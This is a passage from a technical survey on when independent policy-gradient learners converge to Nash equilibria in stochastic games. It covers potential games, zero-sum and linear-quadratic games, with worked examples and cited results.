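Uncoupled rules can still converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and games with a potential. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that knowing a game belongs to such a family gives a player information about the other players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

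Randomness and memory help too. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies players who repeat a one-shot game and see each other's actions. If players remember only the last round, no fixed uncoupled rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium in every game that has one, but remembering two rounds is enough. Each player repeats its action if no player's action changed between the two rounds and its own action is a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Play eventually reaches a deterministic equilibrium by chance and stays there.

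This is exhaustive search, so it can take a very long time. If twenty players have two actions each and there is a single deterministic equilibrium, a random joint action is the equilibrium about once in a million draws.

### Stationary points are as hard to find as equilibria

The impossibility theorem concerns players who lack information about each other, but complete information does not remove the difficulty, because Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute. Etesami (2026) notes in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* that this holds even for finite one-shot games, which are a special case of stochastic games. PPAD problems always have a solution, but the hardest of them have no known polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

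The equivalence theorem extends this hardness to stationary points. A one-state game always satisfies coverage, so its stationary points are exactly its equilibria. In a two-player one-state game, each round of exact gradient play takes little computation. If gradient play always came close enough to a stationary point within polynomially many rounds, it would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time.

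In finite stochastic games with coverage, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, but reaching one is hard. This differs from ordinary optimisation, where gradient ascent quickly finds a nearly stationary point of a smooth, bounded function and the difficulty is knowing whether that point is a global maximum.

Weaker solution concepts do not always avoid the problem. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents receive recommended actions from a shared random signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Giannou and colleagues cite strong lower bounds on the computation needed to find such equilibria in stochastic games where the agents take turns.

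### Strict equilibria attract nearby policies

Convergence results for general stochastic games therefore cover only runs that start close to certain equilibria. The simplest case is a strict equilibrium, where every agent would lose by changing its policy. A strict equilibrium is deterministic, since an agent that randomises between two actions must be indifferent between them.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that such an equilibrium attracts gradient play and gives a minimum size for the region of attraction. Let Δ be the smallest first-order loss from any unused action. For each agent, state and unused action, this loss is the expected discounted number of visits to the state times the amount by which the action falls short of the best one. Let D be the distance from the equilibrium, which is the largest total difference in action probabilities for any agent in any state. With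 n agents, S states, K actions in total across the agents and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem covers all starts with

D ≤ Δ(1 − γ)³ / (8nSK).

Each round then reduces D by at least ηΔ/2 until D reaches zero, so the agents reach the equilibrium in at most ⌈2D/(ηΔ)⌉ rounds. The number of rounds is finite because the slopes don't shrink as the agents approach. At the equilibrium, the slopes still point out of the permitted range, and the projection puts the policies exactly on the boundary.

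Mutual defection in the shared-resource game is an example, if each player has only one action in the ruined state, where their choices don't matter. If both players start by cooperating with probability 0.1 and use a step size of 0.05, that probability falls to 0.055, then 0.008, then exactly 0.

The region where the theorem guarantees convergence is far smaller than the region where the players actually converge. Dividing the rewards by 4 to fit the theorem's range gives Δ = 0.25, which guarantees convergence only from starting points up to a distance of about 0.000002. The players reach mutual defection whenever both start with a probability of cooperating below 0.464, which corresponds to distances up to 0.93.

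### Learning from sampled gradients

Agents that learn from experience have only noisy estimates of their gradients. Giannou and colleagues ask which equilibria still attract them. Write v(π) for the joint gradient, which collects each agent's gradient of its own return. They define an equilibrium π* as stable if

v(π) · (π − π*) < 0

for every other profile π close to π*, so that the joint gradient always points partly back towards it. For a second-order stationary equilibrium, their convergence proof uses the stronger requirement that the left-hand side be at most −μ‖π − π*‖² for some μ > 0.

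Agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that their steps are small enough. The step size in episode k must be proportional to 1/(k + m)ᵖ, where m is a constant and ½ < p ≤ 1. A larger m makes the early steps smaller and failure to converge less likely.

They also derive convergence rates for second-order stationary equilibria. The table shows how fast the squared distance to the equilibrium falls with the number of episodes k, averaged over the runs that stay nearby, with suitably chosen step sizes.

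| What each agent knows about its gradient | Squared distance after k episodes |
|---|---|
| The exact gradient | Falls geometrically with a fixed step size |
| An unbiased estimate with bounded variance | On the order of 1/k |
| Only its own rewards from sampled play | On the order of 1/√k |

In the last case, the agents use REINFORCE, a standard estimator that multiplies the total reward of an episode by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the chosen actions. Its variance grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. The agents therefore choose random actions with a small probability that shrinks over time.

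For deterministic equilibria, a small change called lazy projection gives convergence in finitely many episodes despite the noise. Each agent keeps a running total of all its gradient steps and projects only to choose its policy. Near a deterministic equilibrium, this total moves further and further beyond the boundary, until no single bad estimate can bring it back. With the usual projection, the next bad estimate can move an agent off the boundary after it has reached it.

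These guarantees can't hold from every starting point, because a game may have several equilibria, or cycles that attract the agents. An unlucky series of gradient estimates can also always push the agents out of the region of attraction.

The conditions also exclude every randomised equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues say that a second-order stationary equilibrium that isn't strict is hard to construct, and they know of no argument that rules one out. The performance difference lemma does rule one out. Suppose that at π* an agent has two equally good best actions in some state and uses at least one of them. If it shifts a little probability from that one to the other while the other agents' policies stay fixed, its return does not change. The slope along this shift is zero, so v(π) · (π − π*) is also zero, which violates even the weaker stability condition. With coverage, stable equilibria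 are therefore exactly the strict ones, and the theorems do not apply to games like matching pennies.

### Two regions of attraction in the shared-resource game

In the shared-resource game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both attract gradient play, because the slopes there point out of the permitted range. At the randomised equilibrium, p₁ = p₂ = 0.464, a player's slope doesn't respond to its own probability, and it changes with the other player's probability at the rate

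(5.4 × 0.464 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.464²)², about 5.2.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are therefore about +5.2 and −5.2. A small displacement from the equilibrium grows if both players cooperate with probability slightly above 0.464, or both slightly below it, and shrinks if one is above and the other below by the same amount. The equilibrium is a saddle, so learning converges to it only from starting points on a single curve. With a step size of 0.01, a displacement of both players in the same direction grows by about 5% per round.

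That curve separates the starts that lead to cooperation from those that lead to defection, and for small steps we can calculate it exactly. Let N(p) = 2.7p² + 0.9p − 1. Player 1's slope is N(p₂) and player 2's is N(p₁), both divided by the same positive number, (1 − 0.9p₁p₂)². The common divisor affects the players' speed but not their path. Along the path, N(p₁) dp₁ = N(p₂) dp₂. Integrating both sides shows that

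(0.9p₁³ + 0.45p₁² − p₁) − (0.9p₂³ + 0.45p₂² − p₂)

stays constant until a player reaches 0 or 1. At the saddle the expression is zero, so it must also be zero on every path that leads there. One solution is p₁ = p₂, the line along which the players leave the saddle. Dividing by p₁ − p₂ gives the other, which is the boundary:

0.9(p₁² + p₁p₂ + p₂²) + 0.45(p₁ + p₂) = 1.

Starts for which the left-hand side is above 1 lead to cooperation, and those for which it is below 1 lead to defection.

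| Start (p₁, p₂) | Left-hand side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.79 | Mutual defection |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.13 | Mutual cooperation |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.94 | Mutual defection |
| (1, 0) | 1.35 | Mutual cooperation |

In the last start, one player always cooperates and the other always defects. The cooperator's slope is −1 and the defector's is 2.6, so the defector learns to cooperate faster than the cooperator learns to defect. About 40% of all starts converge to defection and about 60% to cooperation.

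Gradient play therefore converges from every starting point in this game, even though the players have no common function to ascend. Such a function is enough to prove convergence, but convergence does not require one.

### Learning at different speeds in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games have no common function either, but Daskalakis and colleagues show that independent gradient learning can still succeed if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best reply, so the slow player effectively improves its worst-case return.

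For example, suppose player 2's step size in matching pennies is 100 times player 1's. If both step sizes are small, the players' policies follow a flattened ellipse instead of a circle. Player 2's probability of heads moves back and forth between 0 and 1, while player 1's stays between about 0.45 and 0.55. Player 1 can therefore lose at most about 0.1 per round in expectation, whatever player 2 does. Player 2's policy is usually far from equilibrium.

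The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues also gives a guarantee for only one player. For a target error ε, the slow player uses a step size on the order of ε^10.5 and the fast player one on the order of ε⁶. Both learn from sampled play and sometimes act at random. Averaged over the run, the slow player's worst-case result is within ε of the best it can guarantee. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, a mismatch coefficient, and the inverse of the smallest stopping probability. Running the procedure a second time with the roles reversed finds good policies for the other player.

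The step sizes are tiny, and Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to optimise them. For ε = 0.1, the two step sizes differ by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants. The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly, so their learning is not entirely independent. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether a similar result is possible when the players have identical roles, and whether a guarantee can cover the final policy instead of the average over the run.

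An older result by Anne Condon covers games in which only one player moves in each state. If both players repeatedly switch to best replies, they can cycle forever, even with exact Q-values. The same can happen if both use policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to the best actions under the current Q-values. If one player uses policy iteration while the other plays a best reply, they converge.

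Another remedy is to change the objective. Suppose we subtract a small penalty from each player's payoff in matching pennies for departing from fifty-fifty play, so that the slopes become 4y − x and −4x − y. With a step size of 0.05, the distance from the equilibrium then shrinks by about 3% per round instead of growing by 2%. If the equilibrium isn't fifty-fifty, the penalty also moves the rest point away from it, so the penalty must be weak. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* uses regularisation to prove that two decentralised policy gradient methods find approximate equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with concave utilities, a class that includes ordinary zero-sum stochastic games.

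Researchers now aim for guarantees about the players' current policies instead of their average policies. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) does this for players who observe only sampled rewards, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) does it for networks of players.

### Linear-quadratic games

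Linear-quadratic games show most clearly that good stationary points don't guarantee convergence. The state z is a vector of real numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' controls:

z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + Bₙuₙ(t).

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) studies gradient descent in games where each player's cost is quadratic in the state z and in its own control. Player i chooses a matrix Kᵢ and applies the control uᵢ = −Kᵢz, so the same parameters determine its behaviour in every state.

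Stationary points and equilibria remain equivalent here, although shared parameters generally break the equivalence. With the others' matrices fixed, a player faces a standard control problem, the linear-quadratic regulator, for which earlier work had proved that every stationary point is optimal. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that the game's stationary points are exactly its Nash equilibria among linear policies that keep the state from growing without limit. In place of coverage, they require the visited states to vary in every direction, which a sufficiently varied initial distribution ensures.

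They then prove that if an equilibrium is a saddle of the learning dynamics, gradient play with small steps avoids it from almost every nearby start. To see how often equilibria are saddles, they sampled games with two players, a two-dimensional state and one control per player, so that each player learned two numbers. For each setting of the other parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game with a separate numerical method and checked the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there.

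Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that gradient play avoids. The settings differed in three parameters of player 2, which were r, the penalty on its control, q, the weight it puts on the second state variable, and b, the effect of its control on the first. With b = 0, the share was at least 5% for every tested value of q and r. When b varied with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, there were no such games. These findings are hard to reconcile because the parameter ranges overlap at b = 0.

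Mazumdar and colleagues also ran gradient play on two of the saddle games, starting close to the equilibrium with a step size of 0.05. In both games, the players moved away from it and settled into a cycle. Their average policies did not match the equilibrium either, unlike in matching pennies. A three-player game also ended in a cycle.

The percentages measure how often the computed equilibrium is a saddle, not how often learning fails, since a game may have another equilibrium that attracts the players. The cost matrices also came from a narrow, hand-picked family. But the experiments show that cycles occur in small, smooth games without special construction.

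Policy iteration can do better than policy gradients on the same kind of game. In *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024), it was significantly faster and more reliable than two rescaled policy gradient methods on 1,000 random systems, with two and with four players, and it needed no step size. There are proofs that policy gradients converge under additional conditions. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Hambly, Xu and Yang and, for games with regularised costs, a 2024 proof by Aggarwal and colleagues.

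### Steering towards a better equilibrium

When gradient play can converge to several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the agents reach, and it may be a poor one. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes this as one of two main obstacles for independent learners in mixed-interest games. The other is that each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

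Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, try to enlarge the region from which learning reaches a good equilibrium. They use Meta-MAPG, an existing method that adds two corrections to each agent's gradient, one for how the agent's current policy affects its own later updates and one for how it affects the other agents' later updates.

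In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. From a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies, ordinary gradient play reached the cooperative equilibrium in 27.0% of cases and Meta-MAPG in 42.6%. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, success rose from 8% to between 32% and 37%. Testing each correction separately showed that the gain came from the one that accounts for the other agents' updates.

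That correction depends on how the other agents learn, and therefore on their rewards, so the method is not uncoupled. It also doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so the agents would settle somewhere else. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore phase it out once the agents are likely to be in the right region and let ordinary gradient play finish, so that the local guarantee of Giannou and colleagues applies. In the Stag Hunt, phasing out the correction made little difference, with 42.5% success against 41.25% when it was held constant.

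### Removing the rotation

Zhang, Imani and colleagues, whose symmetry test is discussed above, try to remove the part of the joint gradient that causes cycling. They look for the function whose gradient is closest to the joint gradient, on average over the policies that the agents visit, and let the agents climb that function. The average squared difference between the two gradients measures how far the game is from having a common function. In their experiments, which include the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent test games, climbing the closest function made training more stable and raised the final returns.

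Stability alone doesn't bring the agents to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, the joint gradient is pure rotation, and the closest gradient field of a single function is zero everywhere if all points in a disc around the equilibrium get equal weight. Players following that field would stay where they started, usually at a profile that isn't an equilibrium. The paper's bound on the distance from equilibrium allows for this, since it includes the size of the discarded part of the joint gradient. The method also needs all the agents' gradients at once, so it suits training in a simulator better than independent learning.

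### Stability across the whole game

Etesami's paper obtains convergence from any starting point by requiring a stronger form of stability. In its model, each player controls its own local state, and the players affect each other only through their rewards. Each player observes only its own state, actions and payoffs, and updates its policy after every step.

For arbitrary rewards, Etesami proves that each player's average regret, its shortfall relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight, falls roughly as 1/√T over T steps. This makes the history of play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof that the current policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium also assumes variational stability, meaning that the joint gradient points partly towards the equilibrium from everywhere. Giannou and colleagues require this only near the equilibrium. The global condition allows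 only one equilibrium.

### Games that almost have a common function

Other work measures how far a game is from having a common potential function and shows that learning ends correspondingly close to an equilibrium. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) defines a Markov near-potential function Φ with closeness parameter κ. When one agent changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, the change in Φ may differ from the change in the agent's value by at most κ‖πᵢ′ − πᵢ‖, from every starting state. Because the bound shrinks with the size of the policy change, it also limits the difference between the gradients of Φ and of the agent's value, which the convergence proof needs.

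Their learning rule is related to gradient play. Each agent estimates its own Q-values from the states, its actions and its rewards, and in each state it visits, it moves its policy towards the action with the highest estimate. The estimates adjust faster than the policies, so they track the true values. Outside a neighbourhood of the equilibria, whose size depends on κ, the changes in policy keep raising Φ, so the agents end up in a set of approximate equilibria. If Φ doesn't change too abruptly and the game has finitely many equilibria, they stay near a single one.

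Every finite game has a near-potential function Φ, but the resulting guarantee is informative only if κ is small. The function that is zero everywhere qualifies, with κ equal to the largest absolute reward divided by (1 − γ)². With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, κ is 100. A maximiser of Φ is an equilibrium up to an error of κ√(2S). For two states this error is 200, but returns in such a game can differ by at most 20. If κ is zero, the change in Φ exactly equals the gain or loss of any agent that changes its policy alone.

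## Markov potential games: guaranteed convergence and which equilibrium is reached

A near-potential function with closeness parameter zero makes the game a Markov potential game. One function Φ then records every change that a single agent can make:

Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; s) − Φ(π; s) = Vᵢ(s) under (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s) under π

for every agent i, every alternative policy πᵢ′ and every starting state s. Averaging over the initial distribution gives a single number Φ(π), which changes by the same amount as Jᵢ whenever agent i alone changes its policy.

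The main case is a game with identical rewards, where Φ is the common return. The agents' interests can also differ. Leonardos and colleagues show that each agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. In a single round of the shared-resource game, for example, defecting always raises the defector's reward by 1, so the number of defectors is a potential function, even though each defection lowers the other player's reward by 3.

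### Why independent updates climb one function

Since Φ and Jᵢ differ by a term that agent i cannot influence, they have the same gradient with respect to agent i's policy. Projecting each agent's policy separately also gives the same result as projecting the whole profile at once. One round of gradient play is therefore one step of projected gradient ascent on Φ, and no agent needs to know Φ.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* uses this to prove convergence in three steps. Let K be the total number of actions across the agents, R the difference between the largest and smallest values of Φ, and M the largest mismatch coefficient. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

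1. The gradient of Φ cannot change faster than β = 2K/(1 − γ)³ times the distance the policies move. With step size 1/β, each round raises Φ by at least β/2 times the squared length of the policy change.
2. Φ can rise by at most R in total, so the squared lengths of all the changes add up to at most 2R/β. The changes must therefore shrink to zero.
3. A small change means that the new profile is nearly stationary. Gradient domination then limits what any agent could gain by deviating to 4M√S · β times the length of the change, where S is the number of states.

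Together, the steps show that the squared gap, averaged over the first T rounds, is at most ε² once

T ≥ 64 M² R S K / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

The Nash gap, the largest amount any agent could gain by deviating alone, also converges to zero. Every policy profile late enough in learning is therefore an approximate equilibrium, but this does not prove that the policies converge to a single equilibrium.

The third step needs the conditions of the equivalence theorem. The agent that acts twice and cannot tell the two moments apart also does gradient ascent on a single function, its own return, but it can stop at a policy with half the best return.

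### How fast, and what the bounds leave out

The bound is a worst-case guarantee and can be very large. In a game with two states and two agents who have identical rewards and two actions each, a uniform starting state and a discount factor of 0.9 make R at most 10 and M at most 20. The bound for a gap of 0.1 is then about 200 billion rounds.

The number of rounds grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. A single controller would have to choose from all the joint actions, whose number is the product of those counts. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is about 9.8 million. However, the controller's guarantee is stronger because it covers the global optimum.

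*Gradient play in stochastic games* therefore describes the growth as linear in the number of agents. The growth is linear only if R stays fixed, as it does with identical rewards. In a one-state game where each agent's reward depends only on its own action, Φ is the sum of the agents' returns, so R also grows with the number of agents and the bound grows quadratically.

Agents that learn from sampled play need on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, from about 1/ε² updates that each use about 1/ε⁴ steps of play. One factor of 1/ε² in the steps per update comes from the accuracy the gradient estimate needs. The other comes from random actions, which must become rarer as ε shrinks, so the agents learn less about actions they seldom choose. The paper's summary also gives linear growth in the number of agents here, but the number of updates and the steps per update each contain that factor, so the total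 number of samples grows at least quadratically.

Leonardos and colleagues independently obtained the same two exponents, using a different gradient estimate based on an episode's total reward. Their result extends to weighted potential games, in which Φ changes by a fixed positive multiple of each agent's gain, so each agent behaves as if it had its own step size. In ordinal potential games, where only the signs of the changes must agree, they show convergence but give no rate.

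Ding and colleagues improve the dependence on the mismatch coefficient by dropping the visitation factor from the update. Their agents no longer follow the gradient of Φ, so the first step above fails. They instead use the performance difference lemma to bound what happens to Φ when several agents change their policies at once. Their bounds contain two coefficients:

- κ is the largest ratio, over policies and states, of a state's visitation to its starting probability.
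- κ̃ compares visitation with the most favourable distribution instead of the starting one. It is never larger than the number of states, because the uniform distribution is one of the candidates.

With identical rewards, the number of rounds is proportional to κ̃AN / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²), for N agents with A actions each. In the two-state example, this is about eight million, ignoring constants. In games like the long chain, M grows exponentially but κ̃ stays moderate. But with sampled play, the error bound contains κ again.

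Barakat and colleagues extend the rates to potential games with concave utilities. If a simulator can start play from any state and action, the agents do not need to take random actions, and about 1/ε⁴ samples suffice.

| Result | Rounds with exact gradients | Mismatch factor in the rounds | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | 1/ε² | Squared coefficient | 1/ε⁶ |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | 1/ε² | M² | 1/ε⁶ |
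| Ding and colleagues, any potential game | 1/ε² | Fourth power of the smaller of κ and S | 1/ε⁵ |
| The same rule with another step size | 1/ε⁴ | κ̃² | 1/ε⁷ |
| The same rule, identical rewards | 1/ε² | κ̃ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Barakat and colleagues, concave utilities | 1/ε² | Squared coefficient | 1/ε⁵ from play, 1/ε⁴ with a simulator |

Every bound includes some mismatch factor. Most also apply to the average over rounds, so the agents know that a good profile occurred but not in which round.

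All these results assume that the game has a potential function. Ding and colleagues also analyse a method for two players who do not know whether their rewards are identical or opposed. Each player takes two gradient steps per round, using Q-value estimates that change smoothly. In both kinds of game, the average gap is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as T^(−1/6), which is a much slower rate than the bounds above guarantee.

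### A potential game in every state is not enough

Checking whether a game has a potential function is hard because the definition requires comparing returns under all policies. One necessary condition is easier to use. If agents change their policies one at a time and end up with the policies they started with, the gains of the agents that moved must add up to zero, since each gain equals a change in Φ.

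*Gradient play in stochastic games* uses such a loop to show that a game can fail the definition even if each state's immediate rewards form a potential game. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 to a lone defector against −3 for the cooperator. The state records whether both cooperated in the previous round. The game starts in the state that follows mutual cooperation. A "conditional" player cooperates only in that state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is:

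| Player that moves | Old policy | New policy | Other player's policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always defect | Conditional | Conditional | −18 to −10: +8 |
| 2 | Conditional | Always cooperate | Conditional | −10 to −10: 0 |
| 1 | Conditional | Always defect | Always cooperate | −10 to 0: +10 |
| 2 | Always cooperate | Conditional | Always defect | −30 to −21: +9 |

The gains add up to 27, so no potential function exists. In a single round, a player's action affects only the current payoffs, but here it also affects the next state and, through that state, the other player's next action.

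Checking a loop of deterministic policies can fail to show that a game has no potential function. The shared-resource game has none, yet the gains around its four deterministic profiles add up to exactly zero. If player 1 instead alternates between cooperating with probability ½ and always cooperating, the gains add up to about 1.64.

Conversely, Leonardos and colleagues point out that a Markov potential game can contain states where the players' immediate interests are opposed. Suppose two players play matching pennies once, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their choices match and loses 1 to player 2 otherwise. In the next period, player 2 receives a payment worth 2 today after a match and pays the same amount after a mismatch. Both players then get a total of +1 after a match and −1 after a mismatch, so their interests coincide.

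### Conditions that do suffice

The simplest sufficient condition is that each state's immediate rewards form a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect the next state. Such a game is a collection of one-shot games. A second condition, from Leonardos and colleagues, allows actions to affect the state. Each agent's reward must split into a common part and a remainder that does not depend on the agent's own current action, and the agent must also be unable to influence the discounted sum of the remainder through future states.

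Games with decoupled dynamics, like those of Jordan and Kamgarpour, are a more useful family. Suppose each agent's policy depends only on its own local state. If agent i's reward is a common function plus a term that depends only on the others' states and actions, agent i cannot influence that term, so the game has a potential function.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives the example of battery-powered transmitters that share a radio channel. A transmitter's data rate is log(1 + x/(1 + y)), where x is the strength of its own signal and y is the combined strength of all the others. This equals log(1 + x + y) − log(1 + y). The first term is the same for every transmitter, and the second does not depend on the transmitter's own signal. Adding the value of all remaining battery charge to the first term gives a potential function.

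Yan and Liu (2025), in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar way to design rewards. Each agent's reward has a term that depends only on its own state and action, plus a term for each other agent that is the same for both agents in the pair, such as a penalty when two cars come too close. The potential function is the sum of all the individual terms and the pair terms, with each pair counted once. They apply the method to cars crossing an intersection.

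However, their theorems let each agent's policy depend on every agent's state, and then the claim fails. Suppose each of two agents has a local state of 0 or 1, equal to its last action. Agent 1's reward is always 0, and agent 2's reward is its own state. Since agent 1's return never changes, a potential function Φ could not depend on agent 1's policy. But suppose both states start at 0 and agent 2 copies agent 1's state. If agent 1 always chooses 1, agent 2's return falls by 8.1 when it switches to always choosing 0. If agent 1 always chooses 0, the same switch leaves agent 2's return unchanged. Φ would have to change by the same amounts, so it would depend on agent 1's policy, which is a contradiction. The recipe works if each agent's policy depends only on its own local state.

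### A criterion that fails

Mguni and colleagues proposed a more permissive criterion in 2021. It requires a function φ(s, a) that is a potential for the stage game in each state. For any fixed joint action, moving from one state to another must also change every agent's immediate reward by the same amount as it changes φ. They claimed that a single controller who maximises the discounted sum of φ then finds a deterministic Nash equilibrium of the game.

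Fardno and Zahedi (2024), in *Beyond Theorems*, refute this with two agents, whose states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1. Agent 1's action becomes the next state. The rewards are

r₁ = s − (s − a₂)² − 4/(2 − a₂) and r₂ = s − (s − a₂)².

Taking φ = r₂ satisfies the criterion, because the extra term in r₁ depends neither on the state nor on agent 1's action. The controller's best policy is a₁ = 1 and a₂ = s, which keeps the state at 1 and earns φ = 1 in every round. But if agent 2 plays a₂ = s, agent 1 receives s − 4/(2 − s) per round, which is −3 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, so agent 1 would deviate to a₁ = 0.

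The example also works if the states and actions can only be 0 or 1, since the controller's best policy is the same and agent 1 has the same reason to deviate. The criterion fails because agent 1 controls the state and agent 2's policy responds to the state, so agent 1 indirectly controls the extra term. The repeated prisoner's dilemma above also satisfies the criterion, as its rewards do not depend on the state, but it has no potential function. Fardno and Zahedi's example shows that maximising φ may not even give an equilibrium.

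The exact Markov potential condition is demanding, so some work relaxes it, using either near-potential functions or α-potential games, in which a common function matches the agents' gains to within an error α. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies decentralised learning in α-potential games, with applications to congestion.

### Peaks and saddles of the potential

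Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, whereas stochastic games in general need not have one. When Φ is a discounted sum of some φ(s, a), a single controller has a deterministic policy that maximises it. The agents can carry out this policy independently because it requires no coordinated randomness, and no agent can gain by deviating from it because it maximises Φ.

Gradient play may not find that maximum. *Gradient play in stochastic games* describes the shape of Φ around two kinds of equilibrium, assuming coverage, direct parameterisation and a non-constant potential.

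The strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of Φ. At a strict equilibrium, shifting probability to any unused action lowers Φ to first order, and the combined effect of several agents moving at once is of higher order, so every sufficiently small move lowers Φ. Conversely, if an equilibrium is not strict, some agent has a different policy with the same return. By the performance difference lemma, all mixtures of the two policies also have that return, so Φ is flat along the line between them.

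Equilibria in which every agent plays every action with positive probability are saddle points of Φ, with higher values arbitrarily close. No agent can change Φ alone there, but some group of agents can together. If each member of the smallest such group shifts a fraction η of its policy towards the right action, Φ rises roughly in proportion to η^m, where m is the size of the group. Gradient play with small steps never lowers Φ, so agents that start at a nearby profile with higher Φ cannot return to the equilibrium.

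Leaving a saddle can be slow if the group is large. Let x, y and z be the amounts by which three agents' probabilities exceed ½, and suppose each amount starts at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1. Two agents with common payoff xy reach the edge of the permitted range after about 40 rounds, while three agents with common payoff xyz take about 980.

The theorem does not cover equilibria where only some agents randomise, and learning can converge to these. Suppose both agents receive 1 if agent 1 chooses A. If agent 1 chooses B, both receive 2 if agent 2 chooses b and 0 if agent 2 chooses a. If agent 1 starts with probability 0.9 on A and agent 2 with probability 0.9 on a, agent 1 soon plays A with certainty. Agent 2 then stays at a probability of about 0.89 on a, because its choice no longer affects the reward. Both agents receive 1, although they would receive 2 by playing B and b.

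### How far an equilibrium can be from the joint optimum

In the earlier one-shot game with a shared reward, the poor equilibrium yielded half the best payoff. The loss can be much larger. Consider two agents with this common payoff:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 10 | −20 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −20 | 1 |

At (B, B), an agent that switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to −20, so (B, B) is a strict equilibrium and a strict local maximum.

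Let p and q be the agents' probabilities of A. The payoff's slope is 51q − 21 in p and 51p − 21 in q. Besides the two deterministic equilibria, there is a saddle at p = q = 7/17 (about 0.41), where the payoff is −7.6. If both agents take equal small steps, p + q moves away from 14/17, its value at the saddle, so they reach (A, A) from starting points where p + q is above 14/17 and (B, B) from those where it is below. About 34% of all starting points lead to a payoff of 1 instead of 10.

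The ratio between the two payoffs can be arbitrarily large. If the payoff of (B, B) is lowered from 1 to 0.001, it remains a strict equilibrium, and about 32% of starting points lead there. A general guarantee about the quality of equilibria must therefore assume more about the game. Chen and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a natural policy gradient method with best-response dynamics. They extend the price of anarchy, which compares equilibria with the best joint outcome, to Markov potential games, and their bound requires a condition on the payoffs called smoothness.

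When players' rewards differ, even the global maximum of Φ can be bad for everyone. In a single round of the shared-resource game, Φ is the number of defectors, so its maximum is mutual defection. Each player then gets a reward of 1, but would get 3 under mutual cooperation.

### Numerical experiments

*Gradient play in stochastic games* tests exact gradient play on the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, whose state now misreports the previous round with a small probability. The game has no potential function, so only the local guarantee for strict equilibria applies. Both players start with policies that always defect after a report of defection and cooperate with a probability between 0.6 and 1 after a report of mutual cooperation. The table shows how often, with a discount factor of 0.95, they reach the equilibrium in which they cooperate after every report of mutual cooperation. Each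 entry gives the mean and standard deviation over ten batches of 100 runs.

| Probability of a wrong report | Runs that reach the cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.8% ± 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 66.3% ± 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 77.4% ± 2.8 |

A more reliable state makes defection costlier and so enlarges the region from which learning reaches cooperation.

In the second experiment, two agents receive identical rewards. Each chooses between two networks and ends up in the chosen one with probability 1 − e. They earn 2 if both are in network 1, 1 if both are in network 2, and nothing otherwise. Because the agents see which network each of them is in, they can coordinate in many ways, for example by staying together wherever they last met. The game has 13 strict equilibria with different returns.

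In another equilibrium, each agent always chooses network 1 with probability (1 − 3e)/(3(1 − 2e)), so that it ends up there a third of the time. A run that started close to this equilibrium moved away from it, as expected from the saddle result. Runs from random starts reached different strict equilibria. The common return rose in every round. The gap fell to zero, but not steadily, so an agent's possible gain from deviating can grow for a while even as Φ rises.

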